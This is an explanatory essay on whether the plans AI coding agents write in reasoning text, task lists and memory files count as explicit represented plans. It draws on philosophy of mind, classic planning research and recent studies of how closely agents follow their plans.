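# Do the plans that AI agents write down count as represented plans, and whose plans are they?

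## Where AI agents write plans, and why it matters whether the plans are real

The term "AI agent" now usually means a computer system that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each step. These agents repair software, search the web and run experiments, and as they work they write a good deal about what they will do next. Some of this text looks just like a plan, with numbered steps in order and the finished ones ticked off. It is harder to settle whether it is a plan in the sense used in theories of agency. The answer depends on how the text is produced, where it goes, and what happens to it afterwards.

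### From text to action

A language model is a trained neural network that continues a text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, define a language model by the distribution it has learned, P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), which gives the probability of each possible next token wᵢ given all the tokens before it. After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" have some probability. The software around the network draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of output takes several hundred such passes.

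The model's context is the text it continues. In an agent, the context holds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. Its maximum size is called the context window. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change while the agent works, so the details of the task have to come from the context. Trott calls these models essentially stateless in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, meaning that one pass leaves no memory in the network for the next.

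Most current models write reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, this text typically contains restatements of the problem, attempts at a solution, checks on intermediate results, and abandoned approaches. The model produces it one token at a time, like any other output. Because the text joins the context, everything that comes later can depend on it.

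A model alone produces only text. Editing a file or running a test requires an ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold (companies often call it a harness). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin 2026) describes how the scaffold works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles the context and sends it to the model, which outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no further request. One instruction from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

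The model, the scaffold and the files that the scaffold stores make up the agent system. People who build agents divide it in much the same way. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, separate the weights, the context and the harness, and treat memory as state that developers have moved out of the model. Trott keeps the parts separate in order to assign credit correctly. A model with a calculator gets more sums right than the same model without one, so "language models can do arithmetic" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether the model or the calculator did the sums. "Language models can plan" has the same ambiguity. However, training can fit a model to its harness. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI insider who says that the company trains its Codex models with the harness present, so that tool use and the execution loop are part of what the model has learned.

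A run is one continuous use of the model on one context, and it ends when a person or the scaffold closes or clears that context. Runs routinely end this way during long tasks because the context fills up. Codex instead compacts a full context by replacing the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted and unreadable to the user, and the run continues. Clearing leaves none of the earlier text, and engineers sometimes build it into the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the company added context resets to its scaffold.

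### A date parser to repair

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a date parser that reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April. The model first writes reasoning text in which it concludes that the error appears only in dates with slashes, so the fault is probably in the branch of the code that handles them, and that a failing test would confirm this. Next it calls a task-list tool and enters four items: find the fault, write a failing test, patch the code, and run all the tests. After completing the first two, it saves a progress file with the location of the fault, the name of the new test, and the two remaining steps.

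The scaffold then clears the context, and a new run starts with the same weights but none of the earlier text. It first opens the progress file, then patches the parser and runs the tests. The user sees a single job, but the run that wrote the patch never had the reasoning about slashes in its context.

### Reasoning text, task lists and memory files

A written plan is text that sets out intended future steps. The example contains all three kinds: plans in reasoning text, in a task list and in a memory file. They differ in who writes, stores and can read them.

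In reasoning text, a plan is usually a sentence or two about what to try next. The model that writes it is also its main reader, in the sense that the plan is part of the context from which later tokens are generated. A plan that exists only in the reasoning lasts at most as long as the context, and it is lost sooner if the reasoning is removed first. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not carry reasoning from one turn into the next, where a turn is everything between a user's message and the final reply. The GPT-5.6 models do carry it forward. Anthropic's recent models also keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, but changing models partway through a conversation can remove it, as a switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 does.

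When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it showed users Claude's reasoning "in raw form". Under its current documentation, users see at most a summary written by a different model, and with newer Claude models they get even that only on request. The full reasoning is sent with the response in encrypted form. The application returns it unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers summaries on request. A person who reads "I'll check the slash branch first" on the screen may therefore be reading a second model's paraphrase of a longer passage, while the first model continues from the passage itself. Testing whether reasoning text guides action requires the raw version, which outsiders can get from models with published weights but not from these two companies' services.

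This already limits research on agents in ordinary use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 670 contained any reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggested to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich that the text was summarised. Most of the plans in their data came from the ordinary messages that agents write between tool calls.

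A task list has a more definite form. The model writes it by calling a tool, and the scaffold stores each item with a status. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an item starts as pending, moves to in progress and ends as completed, and the model can delete items it no longer needs. An application can display the list to show the user the agent's progress, and the model can retrieve it with another tool call. In Codex the equivalent tool is update_plan. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, the scaffold also uses the stored list during compaction, so the steps and their status survive when it condenses the conversation.

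Task lists are less standard than they were a year ago. Claude Code now supplies its task-list tools by default only to older models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic writes that newer ones "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Vaughan reports that OpenAI switched update_plan off by default on 31 August 2026. Developers had connected Codex to outside task trackers such as Jira, and the model sometimes updated the tracker, sometimes its own list and sometimes both, until the two showed different progress. An agent may thus get through the whole date-parser repair with no list. It would then keep track of the steps through its reasoning text, the record of past tool calls in the context, or something inside the model.

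Of the three, only the memory file is designed for use in a later run. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the model requests an operation, such as creating a file or replacing a line in it, and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer controls and returns the result as text. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction to the context telling the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress, since the context "might be reset at any moment". For long software projects, Anthropic recommends a pattern close to the date-parser case. In the first session, the model sets up a progress log and a checklist of features. In each later session, it starts by reading both and updates the log before the session ends.

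These files are stored outside the model, so others can change them. The developer decides where they are kept, how large they can grow and when to delete them, and the model reads whatever text the application returns, whether or not a model wrote it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of text that carry over between Claude Code sessions: instructions that the user writes, and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. In its guide to modernising old code, OpenAI suggests starting with files that set out how planning is to work in a project. The author of a progress file can therefore be a model, a person, or both.

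Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich have evidence that the three kinds of text are often not copies of one plan, so speaking of "the agent's plan" means choosing one of them over the others. Agents used task-list tools in 1,211 of the sessions in their data, and 535 sessions contained both a task list and plans in prose. They compared the two with F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, and the average was 0.275. Part of the gap is measurement error. A language model had picked the planned steps out of the prose, and when they checked 171 of these steps by hand, they judged that 33 were not in the text. Errors on that scale would lower the score, but hardly from near 1 to 0.275. They explain the gap by the different scales of the two kinds of plan. An agent tends to write its task list early and in the terms of the user's request, whereas it writes its prose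 plans later, after it has read some code, and these cover only the next few steps. In the date-parser case, "patch the code" on the list might correspond to three or four sentences of prose about particular functions.

### Why it matters what counts as a plan

The question comes largely from work on the risks of advanced AI. Joseph Carlsmith's widely discussed argument that power-seeking AI may be an existential risk concerns systems that do what he calls agentic planning, meaning that they make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Whether the argument covers a given agent depends on what counts as having a plan, and on whether the model or the whole agent system has it. If the model is the planner, tests on the model alone might reveal the planning, and deleting a progress file would not end it. If the agent system is the planner, the same model might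 plan in one scaffold but not in another, and a person who edits the progress file is editing the plan.

The repair of the date parser raises three separate questions. Is the four-item list a represented plan, meaning a distinct item in the system that has content and that the system can use directly because of that content? Does the text drive the action, or would the model have found the fault, written the test and patched the code in the same order without it? And since the run that wrote the progress file ended before the patch began, does the plan belong to the model, to that run or to the whole agent system?

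## What it takes for a system to have an explicit plan

Whether the four-item list in the date-parser repair is a plan depends partly on what a plan is, and there are two ways to test for planning. A behavioural criterion is based only on what a system does in varied circumstances. By this test, a system plans if it reaches its destination by train when the flights are full and by bus when the trains stop, whatever goes on inside it. The list is then at most a clue that the agent plans, since an agent could pass the test without one. An architectural criterion requires certain inner parts or processes, such as a stored plan that the system consults, and the list might be the required part.

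### Two definitions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the central example of a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then makes it. We usually describe such a person as using a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and as selecting actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. Carlsmith sets aside the dispute over whether human brains really work this way. He counts a system as an agentic planner if it does something close enough to this description to justify the same predictions about its behaviour. He imposes no specific constraints on its algorithms or forms of representation. The system doesn't need an explicitly represented objective, and its planning doesn't have to be easy for observers to recognise.

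By this standard MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, is an agentic planner, while thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires are not. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, which follows complex and flexible strategies in the computer game StarCraft, because he doesn't know whether it does something close enough to explicitly representing the long-term consequences of its actions. He can treat inner structure as evidence of planning without requiring any particular architecture, because the matches AlphaStar has played are only a sample of what it could do, and facts about its inner workings would help to predict the rest.

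*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) includes internal structure in its definition of an optimizer. An optimizer is a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. The paper rejects behaviour as the test because anyone can assign an objective to anything, such as assigning a bottle cap the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly.

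The two definitions could conflict when applied to a real system. Suppose engineers train a network to imitate a route planner until its routes are equally good, even in cities it has never encountered, and the network uses learned associations with no search. It would be a planner by Carlsmith's standard as long as the predictions held up, but Hubinger and colleagues would deny that it is an optimizer. Perhaps no network could generalise so well without something like search, but Hubinger and colleagues write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

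Neither definition requires an explicit plan. Carlsmith's requires nothing explicit. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit objective, and plans are among the things the system searches through. A chess program that searches afresh before each move, keeping no plan from the previous one, is an optimizer by their definition. A definition that requires an explicit plan is therefore stricter than either in at least one respect.

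### Inside which system?

The phrase "within the system" is ambiguous when the plan is text in a file. The progress file in the date-parser repair is part of the whole agent system, but it is outside the neural network, which receives the text only as input. The definition leaves open which of these is the system. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in neural networks that learn to search, but they also apply the definition to learning algorithms and planning algorithms. Carlsmith, too, allows that an agentic planner might consist of many parts that do not plan individually.

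With the wider boundary, a coding agent may also have something close to an explicit objective function. The failing test for the date parser returns pass or fail for any patch. If the agent system writes three patches, runs the test on each and keeps one that passes, it has searched in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues require. A person can find every part of this search, because the candidates are in files and the scoring is in the test program. But a search over patches would not show that the agent had compared its four-step plan with any other plan.

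### Being able to plan, and acting from a plan

In a later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith separates the capability for agentic planning from what he calls planning-driven behaviour. A system has the capability if it can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose among them by some criteria and carry them out. Its behaviour in a particular case is planning-driven only if such a process drives it. A language model might be able to plan well and still write a given passage without predicting the passage's consequences or weighing them against others. People can plan too, but they sometimes act without planning. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives the example of pulling one's hand away from a hot stove.

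For an agent that writes plans, the distinction raises two questions. The first is whether planning produced the list, so that the model included "write a failing test" because of what a failing test would achieve. The second is whether the written list then produced the tool calls. The answers can differ. A model might write the list only because its training data contained many such lists for bug repairs, and then work through it item by item. It might also choose the steps carefully and then ignore them.

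Carlsmith adds a condition he calls adequate execution coherence. The system's later behaviour must be consistent enough to carry out the plan it has chosen, without dropping it for some contradictory priority. People often fail to meet this condition, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and don't. In a more recent essay, Carlsmith says he thinks existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation that he lists, including these.

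### The chess program and its queen

In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes. Dennett had heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

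Dennett aimed his example at Fodor's account of belief and intention. On that account, to intend something is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation that means it. The relation consists in how the representation functions, including what it combines with and what it causes. The chess program seems to have the belief without the representation. Fodor replied that the account covers only core cases, in which the belief or intention is an event that helps cause what follows. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He also distinguished representations from the rules for handling them. The chess program explicitly represents the positions of the pieces, but it may conform to a rule about queens without representing that rule, so long as it never consults the rule. If consulting a rule helps cause the behaviour, the system must represent the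 rule explicitly.

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways a chess program could bring its queen out early with no such representation. It might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and score moves by how aggressive they are. Few early moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program turns to its queen too soon. Or it might have weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. The tendency then comes partly from how the opponents play. The program might also contain an instruction to move the queen early and execute it without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

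Cummins mentions one further possibility and calls it boring. The code contains nothing about queens, but it has a general rule about deploying the highest-rated piece. From this rule, the running program constructs the goal "deploy the queen". The goal is then explicit, although someone reading only the code would not find it. The place to look for explicit representations is the running system.

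Coding agents raise the same difficulty as the chess program. An agent that always finds the fault, writes a failing test, patches the code and runs the tests behaves as if it had a four-step plan, and a user who assumes it has one will correctly predict its next step. But training may have given the model a disposition to do these things in this order, in which case nothing in the agent need represent the order. A written list of the steps does represent it, which nothing in Dennett's example did. The list doesn't by itself have a causal role in what the agent does, though, because an agent could accurately describe its habit and then act from the habit.

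### Explicit for whom?

The list is explicit to anyone who reads English. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, proposed measuring explicitness instead by how much computation a particular creature has to perform to extract the information. The numeral "5" encodes the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, because most people have to work out the root. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall it. Explicitness is thus a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Writing something in a natural language doesn't guarantee that it is explicit. Most people can't readily extract the meaning of "Police police police police police", although it is a grammatical English sentence.

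By this measure, Claude's encrypted reasoning is more explicit for the model than for its users. In the date-parser repair, the progress file is a more explicit plan for the patch than "Patch the code" because the file gives the location of the fault, which the model would otherwise have to work out.

Cummins makes a related point about which system has access to a representation. A chess program that runs on an ordinary computer is stored on the computer's disk, so in a sense the computer represents all the program's rules. But the interpreter reads those rules in order to run the program, and the chess program itself has no access to them. Similarly, a task list might remain on the user's screen after the scaffold has cleared the context. The user can still read it, but the next run of the model can't unless something puts it back into the context.

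### The work that a representation does

William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that researchers call too many things representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) he sets what he calls the job description challenge, which requires anyone who claims that a state is a representation to explain how it serves as one in the system. His chapter *Representation in classical computational theories* uses this demand to challenge a standard way of understanding the symbols in computer models of the mind. According to Sprevak, who reviewed the book, Ramsey argues that scientists could redescribe many supposed representations as causal relays or dispositions and lose very little. In a doorbell, which is a simple relay, pressing the button closes a circuit and the bell rings. Adding that the current represents a visitor explains nothing further.

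Ramsey accepts some cases of representation. Many classical computer models contain a simulation of the thing they reason about. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Representation Reconsidered*, another review of the book, these pass his test because treating the inner states as representations explains how the system solves its problem.

Plans are a hard case because their main job is to direct behaviour, which a relay also does. Ward (2026) takes up Ramsey's challenge for directive states, which direct a system towards an outcome. On Ward's account, such a state is a representation only if it is separable from particular behaviours, so that it can contribute to the same outcome through different ones. We can apply this condition to the item "write a failing test". In one project the item might lead the agent to add a function to an existing test file, and in another to install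 a testing tool first. If the first test unexpectedly passes, the agent might write a second. These actions all serve the outcome that the item describes, so its content helps to explain them. If the item only ever set off one fixed command, it would be a relay, even though it is written in English.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply similar conditions to the internal states of language models. They separate the requirement that a state carry information about the world from the requirement that it help produce the system's behaviour. One of their examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller program to guess the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and its guesses were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This is evidence that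 the activity carries information about the board. Showing that the model uses this information also requires evidence that its output depends on that activity.

Goldstein and Levinstein focus on activations and set aside the text that models produce. When the plan is a written task list, a reader can tell without a second program that it is about finding a fault and patching it, but it is much less obvious whether the agent uses the list.

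### A clear case: STRIPS

Older planning programs have explicit plans by all of these standards. One of the first was STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. It describes the world as a list of facts. It describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. A much simplified version might have two actions:

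- go(x, y) requires the robot to be in room x. Afterwards the robot is in y and no longer in x.
- push(b, x, y) requires the robot and object b to be in room x. Afterwards both are in y and neither is in x.

Suppose the robot is in the hall, a box is in the store, and there is also an office. The goal is to have the box in the hall. The planner looks for an action that would make this true and finds push(box, store, hall), which requires the robot to be in the store. That requirement isn't met, so it becomes a new goal. Going to the office would not achieve it. Going to the store would, and the requirement for that action already holds, since the robot is in the hall. The planner stores the result:

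1. go(hall, store)
2. push(box, store, hall)

These two lines are in the computer's memory before the robot moves. A second program reads the first line and sends the robot to the store. If someone changed "store" to "office" in that line, the robot would go to the office. Shakey's execution program also compared the plan with the current record of the world during execution, so it could repeat a failed step or call for a new plan. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible plans for those that do well by some objective. Here the objective is that the box ends up in the hall.

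STRIPS is such a clear case because engineers wrote the search and the execution as separate, readable programs. They can trace how the planner arrived at each line and how each line moves the robot. A task list from a language model can be just as readable as the two lines above, but the processes that produced it and respond to it are both in a network's weights, where nobody can simply read them.

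### Five conditions

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions for a system to have an explicit plan, though none of them includes all five.

1. *A distinct item with content about future steps.* While it operates, the system contains an item, such as a piece of text, a data structure or a pattern of activations, that is separate from its general dispositions and sets out actions it has not yet taken, in order if the order matters. Fodor's demand for explicit representation supports this, as does Cummins's advice to look at the running system.
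2. *Usability by the system itself.* The system that is to act can take the item as input and extract the steps with little further processing. This follows Kirsh on computation and Cummins on access.
3. *Selection for expected results.* The system produced or adopted these steps, in preference to others open to it, because it predicted that they would lead to an outcome it was pursuing. Carlsmith and Hubinger and colleagues both make selection of this kind central.
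4. *Guidance by content.* The system acts as it does partly because the item sets out these steps. If the item had set out different steps, the system would have acted differently in a corresponding way. This draws on Fodor, Ramsey and Ward, and on Carlsmith's idea of planning-driven behaviour.
5. *Persistence with revision.* The item or a copy of it stays in use until the system has finished the steps or given them up, and the system changes it on learning that it will not work. Carlsmith's execution coherence supports the persistence. For revision the closest support is Cummins, who holds that a belief must be open to assessment against evidence. Applying this to plans goes beyond what he wrote.

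A system selects a plan if it checks a candidate against the goal and would have looked further if the candidate had failed, or if it adopts someone else's plan for the same sort of reason. The definition doesn't require it to rank many alternatives. People often act on the first workable idea, and STRIPS can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal. An employee can likewise have a plan that a manager devised.

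A task list can affect an agent without guiding it by its content. If someone replaced the list with random characters and the agent stopped working, this would show that the list had some influence, but only in the way that a broken relay can stop a machine. Better evidence of guidance by content would be that changing "write a failing test" to "write a test for dates with dots" made the agent write that test.

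A system can also lack an explicit plan in this sense and still plan in Carlsmith's sense. His definition doesn't require a distinct item, so his argument about power-seeking could still apply to an agent that fails only that condition.

### Trying the conditions on simple cases

A recipe in a cookbook sets out future steps clearly, but the book can't use them. When a cook chooses the recipe for tonight's dinner, keeps it open on the counter and replaces the cream with yoghurt because the shop has run out, the cook has an explicit plan and the printed page is part of it. The same text becomes part of a plan when a system uses it to guide its actions.

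Like a plan, a weather forecast is about the future, but the forecaster does nothing to make it come true. If the predicted rain doesn't come, the forecast was wrong, whereas if a cook plans to add onions and forgets, the mistake is in the cooking. This matters for language models because their basic training consists of predicting text. When an agent writes "Next I will patch the code", it might be accurately predicting what it is going to do anyway. The sentence would then fail the guidance requirement, even if every later action matched it.

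An ordinary thermostat has a setting that affects the heating, but the setting contains no steps and the thermostat compares no options. A programmable thermostat is a harder case. It can store a schedule, such as 20 degrees at six in the morning and 16 at ten at night. The schedule is a distinct item about future steps, and the device uses it to control the heating. But the device did not choose the schedule for its results and does not revise it, even when the house is empty for a week. The plan, if there is one, therefore belongs to whoever programmed the device. If the conditions did not require selection and revision, a great many timers would count as having explicit plans.

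Carlsmith discusses a business plan that a language model writes in response to the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:". He says this isn't agentic planning if the model doesn't write it to select actions that promote its own objectives. The text may set out future steps very well, and the model can use it while it remains in the context. But the model opens no shop and hires no staff, so the text doesn't guide any actions. If a user later gave the same text to an agent with a budget and told it to begin, the agent might adopt the plan and act on it.

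The date-parser task list falls between the business plan and STRIPS. It is a distinct item, and the model writes it before taking any of its steps. The model can read it, and the progress file carries the last two steps into the second run.

It is harder to tell whether the agent selected the steps. The model had reasoned beforehand that a failing test would confirm its guess about the fault, which looks like a choice based on an expected result. But the four steps are also the usual way to fix a bug, and a model could produce them, along with a plausible reason, without comparing them with alternatives. The match between the list and the actions doesn't show whether the list guided the agent either, because an agent that habitually repaired bugs in this order would produce the same match. The repair also gives no evidence about whether the agent would revise its plan, because nothing went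 wrong. If the patch had fixed dates with slashes but broken dates with dots, an agent that added a step for dates with dots and then carried it out would have revised its plan, while one that repaired the dots first and changed the list afterwards would only have been keeping a record.

The table shows how far a reader can tell from the text alone that a written plan like this one meets each condition, and what other evidence would be needed to establish the rest.

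| Condition | Met at sight? | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct item with content about future steps | Yes. The text is there to read. | Only that the agent wrote it before it took the steps, which time stamps can show |
| Usability by the system itself | Mostly. The model can read text in its context. | That the text, or the file holding it, does reach the context of the run that acts |
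| Selection for expected results | No. A chosen list and a habitual one can look identical. | That the system would have written or adopted other steps if it had expected these to fail |
| Guidance by content | No. Matching actions could come from habit. | That changing the steps in the text changes the actions in a corresponding way |
| Persistence with revision | In part. Stored copies and edits are visible. | That the system still uses the stored copy, and that its edits direct later actions and do not merely record earlier ones |

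## How written plans guide action, and how often agents follow them

Shakey's execution program read each line of its plan and sent the robot wherever the line specified. A person with a shopping list picks things up in whatever order the shop has them, and leaves out the leeks if they look old. Researchers argued about this difference in how a plan guides action in the 1980s and early 1990s. An agent that repairs a date parser can resemble either case, depending on its scaffold.

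### Programs and directions

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted two views of how an agent uses a plan. On the first view, a plan is a program. A planner does all the reasoning and produces a list of basic actions, which a simple mechanism called the executive carries out in order. The executive has no information about the task beyond what the plan contains. It checks the conditions the planner specified, and if it runs into a problem, it stops and returns control to the planner.

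Agre and Chapman, who worked at MIT's AI laboratory, had several objections to this view. In realistic settings, producing such plans takes an unmanageable amount of computation. The world also changes while the plan runs. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may see another pen on a desk just outside the door, but a mechanism with no information about why it is going to the kitchen will walk past it. The plan would need more detail than any planner could supply. Finally, something has to connect the words of the plan with things in the world. "Put block A on block B" is easy to follow if every block has a bar code, but picking out the right suitcase at an airport can take a lot of knowledge.

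They preferred the view that using a plan is like following directions in ordinary language. They asked three people who didn't know the area to walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions were to go left out of the door to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, turn left up the hill and take the first right. The directions didn't mention that Essex Street had no sign at that corner or that a fence forced a short detour. "The hill" was clear enough because only one hill was visible from there. All three found the station. A plan of this kind is one of several resources a person uses while repeatedly deciding what to do next.

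Agre and Chapman proposed that people use their own plans much as they use other people's. If so, it matters little that the second run in the date-parser repair is reading notes from an earlier run with the same weights. The second run still has to work out what "patch the slash branch" means in the code it finds.

They had also built a program called Pengi, which plays a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Sometimes no cube is in line with a bee, and the penguin has to kick one cube so that it stops against another, walk round it, and kick it again. A planner would write this as four steps. Pengi writes no plan, but it may make the same four moves, because at each moment it detects an arrangement on the screen that makes the next move worthwhile. The planner's executive makes the last kick because it has reached line four, whereas Pengi makes it because the kick will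 probably hit the bee. Comparing the moves with the four-line plan would show a perfect match in both cases.

### Improvisation and commitment

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, gave plans an even smaller role. As an anthropologist at Xerox, she studied people using a photocopier whose help system tried to infer their plans. She begins by contrasting two ways of navigating. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves and stars, and can point to the island at any moment but can't describe the course. Suchman argues that all action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have plans. Nobody can foresee the exact circumstances, so a plan made in advance has to be vague, and a vague plan can't determine what a person does.

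She also claims that people can always describe an action afterwards so that it seems to have followed a rational plan, and that they often recognise a goal only once they have reached it. An orderly account of an action is therefore poor evidence that a plan produced it.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended plans against this view. They quote an example from Suchman's 1987 book, in which a canoeist plans a route through rapids and then effectively abandons it once in the water. Vera and Simon reply that a canoeist who expects to abandon the route would be foolish to set out. They argue that most plans are strategies for choosing each action according to current information, not fixed sequences, and that Suchman overlooks this. A good plan for running rapids, they say, includes ways of recovering from mistakes.

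This is a fair description of many plans, but it fits the four-item task list less well, because the list contains no strategies for recovery. If the agent has any, they are in the model's weights or in text written elsewhere. Clancey draws a similar distinction in a reply also titled *Situated Action*. He accuses Vera and Simon of confusing structures in the brain with the representations that people perceive and handle in their surroundings, and says that this distorts how people understand written plans.

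The philosopher Michael Bratman gave plans a firmer role in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People settle some questions in advance because they have limited time to think and need to fit what they do now with what they will do later. On Bratman's account, a plan is a commitment that shapes later deliberation. It raises new questions, since someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday has to decide how to get to the airport. It also rules out conflicting options, such as lunch at home that day. The plan can leave out details and can be revised, but the person doesn't reconsider it without a reason.

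Two agents could act alike even if only one were committed to its plan. Suppose that at every step an agent compares patching the parser immediately with writing a test first, and always chooses the test. Its actions match its list, but it isn't committed to it. An agent with a plan in Bratman's sense would treat the matter as settled and think about which test to write. If patching first became slightly more attractive halfway through, the uncommitted agent would switch, while the committed one would probably carry on.

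### Scaffolds that dispatch the steps, and scaffolds that don't

In some scaffolds, code reads the plan and hands out the steps. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, built four research systems of this kind. The model first declares a planning mode, and an ordinary program then sends the task to the matching executor:

- The *predefined* executor has the model write a complete plan, then goes through it in order without changes.
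- The *sequential* executor carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary.
- The *hierarchical* executor divides the task into subgoals and passes them to separate workers.
- The *search* executor has the model write several competing plans, at most four, tries each from a fresh start, and lets a judge choose the best attempt.

The program view fits the predefined executor well for the order of steps. If someone deleted "write a failing test" from the date-parser list, the code would go straight from finding the fault to patching it. Within a step, the directions view fits better, because each step is an English phrase and the model still has to work out which file it refers to and what would count as finishing it. The sequential executor also avoids one of Agre and Chapman's criticisms. They compared systems that replan only after a failure to a driver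 who waits for the car to hit something before changing direction, but this executor examines the result of every step.

In other scaffolds, such as Claude Code with its task-list tools and Codex with update_plan, no code acts on the list. The scaffold stores the items, but the model chooses every tool call. Oota and colleagues tested a comparable arrangement, which they call Plan+ReAct. The model writes a plan, which goes into its context, and then works in a plain loop in which it reasons, takes one action and sees the result.

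Deleting an item such as "write a test" from such a list might change nothing, because the model might write the test anyway. The list is one resource in a context that also contains error messages and source code, much like plans as described by Suchman and by Agre and Chapman. Bratman's account fits only if an item in the context stops the model from reconsidering the same question, and nothing in the scaffold ensures that.

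Guidance by content, one of the five conditions for an explicit plan, therefore holds partly by design when code dispatches the plan's steps. When no code does this, whether the plan's content guides the agent's actions is an open question, and researchers usually start by measuring how closely the actions match the plan.

### When developers supply the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 trajectories, each the record of one attempt at a task, from a bug-fixing scaffold called SWE-agent. They ran four models under eight plan settings, mainly on 497 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection drawn from real software projects. The agents did not write these plans. SWE-agent's developers put one standard plan into the model's instructions, and Liu and colleagues removed it or altered it. It has four phases:

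1. *Navigation* (N): find and read the relevant files.
2. *Reproduction* (R): write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. *Patch* (P): edit the code.
4. *Validation* (V): run that test, and further new ones, on the patched code.

A program labelled each action with a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those that two of the researchers gave to 320 actions by hand. The measure of plan compliance (PC) combines three fractions:

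- PPC = plan phases that appear in the run ÷ phases in the plan
- POC = the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ phases in the plan
- PPF = phases in the plan ÷ all phases that are in the plan, the run or both
- PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one example, the agent wrote and ran reproduction tests (R) in steps 1 to 4, explored the code (N) in steps 5 to 7, made its first edit (P) in step 8 and began validation (V) in step 10. All four phases appear, so PPC is 1. N, R, P and V first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising series is 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. If no action fell outside the four phases, PPF is 1 and PC is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91, although the patch didn't fix the bug.

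In another failed attempt, the agent went from navigation to a patch and submitted it. PPC and POC are both 2/4, which gives a PC of 0.63 if PPF is again 1, so a run can skip half the plan and still score fairly high. The labels also limit what POC can detect, because a new test counts as reproduction before the first code edit and as validation after it. Under the standard plan, these phases therefore can't occur out of order, and POC falls below 1 only if a phase is missing or navigation comes late.

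Compliance varied a good deal between models. Devstral-small, a coding model, nearly always followed the four phases in order but often added other actions, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but often skipped phases, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in successful runs than in failed ones, but the other two models did not.

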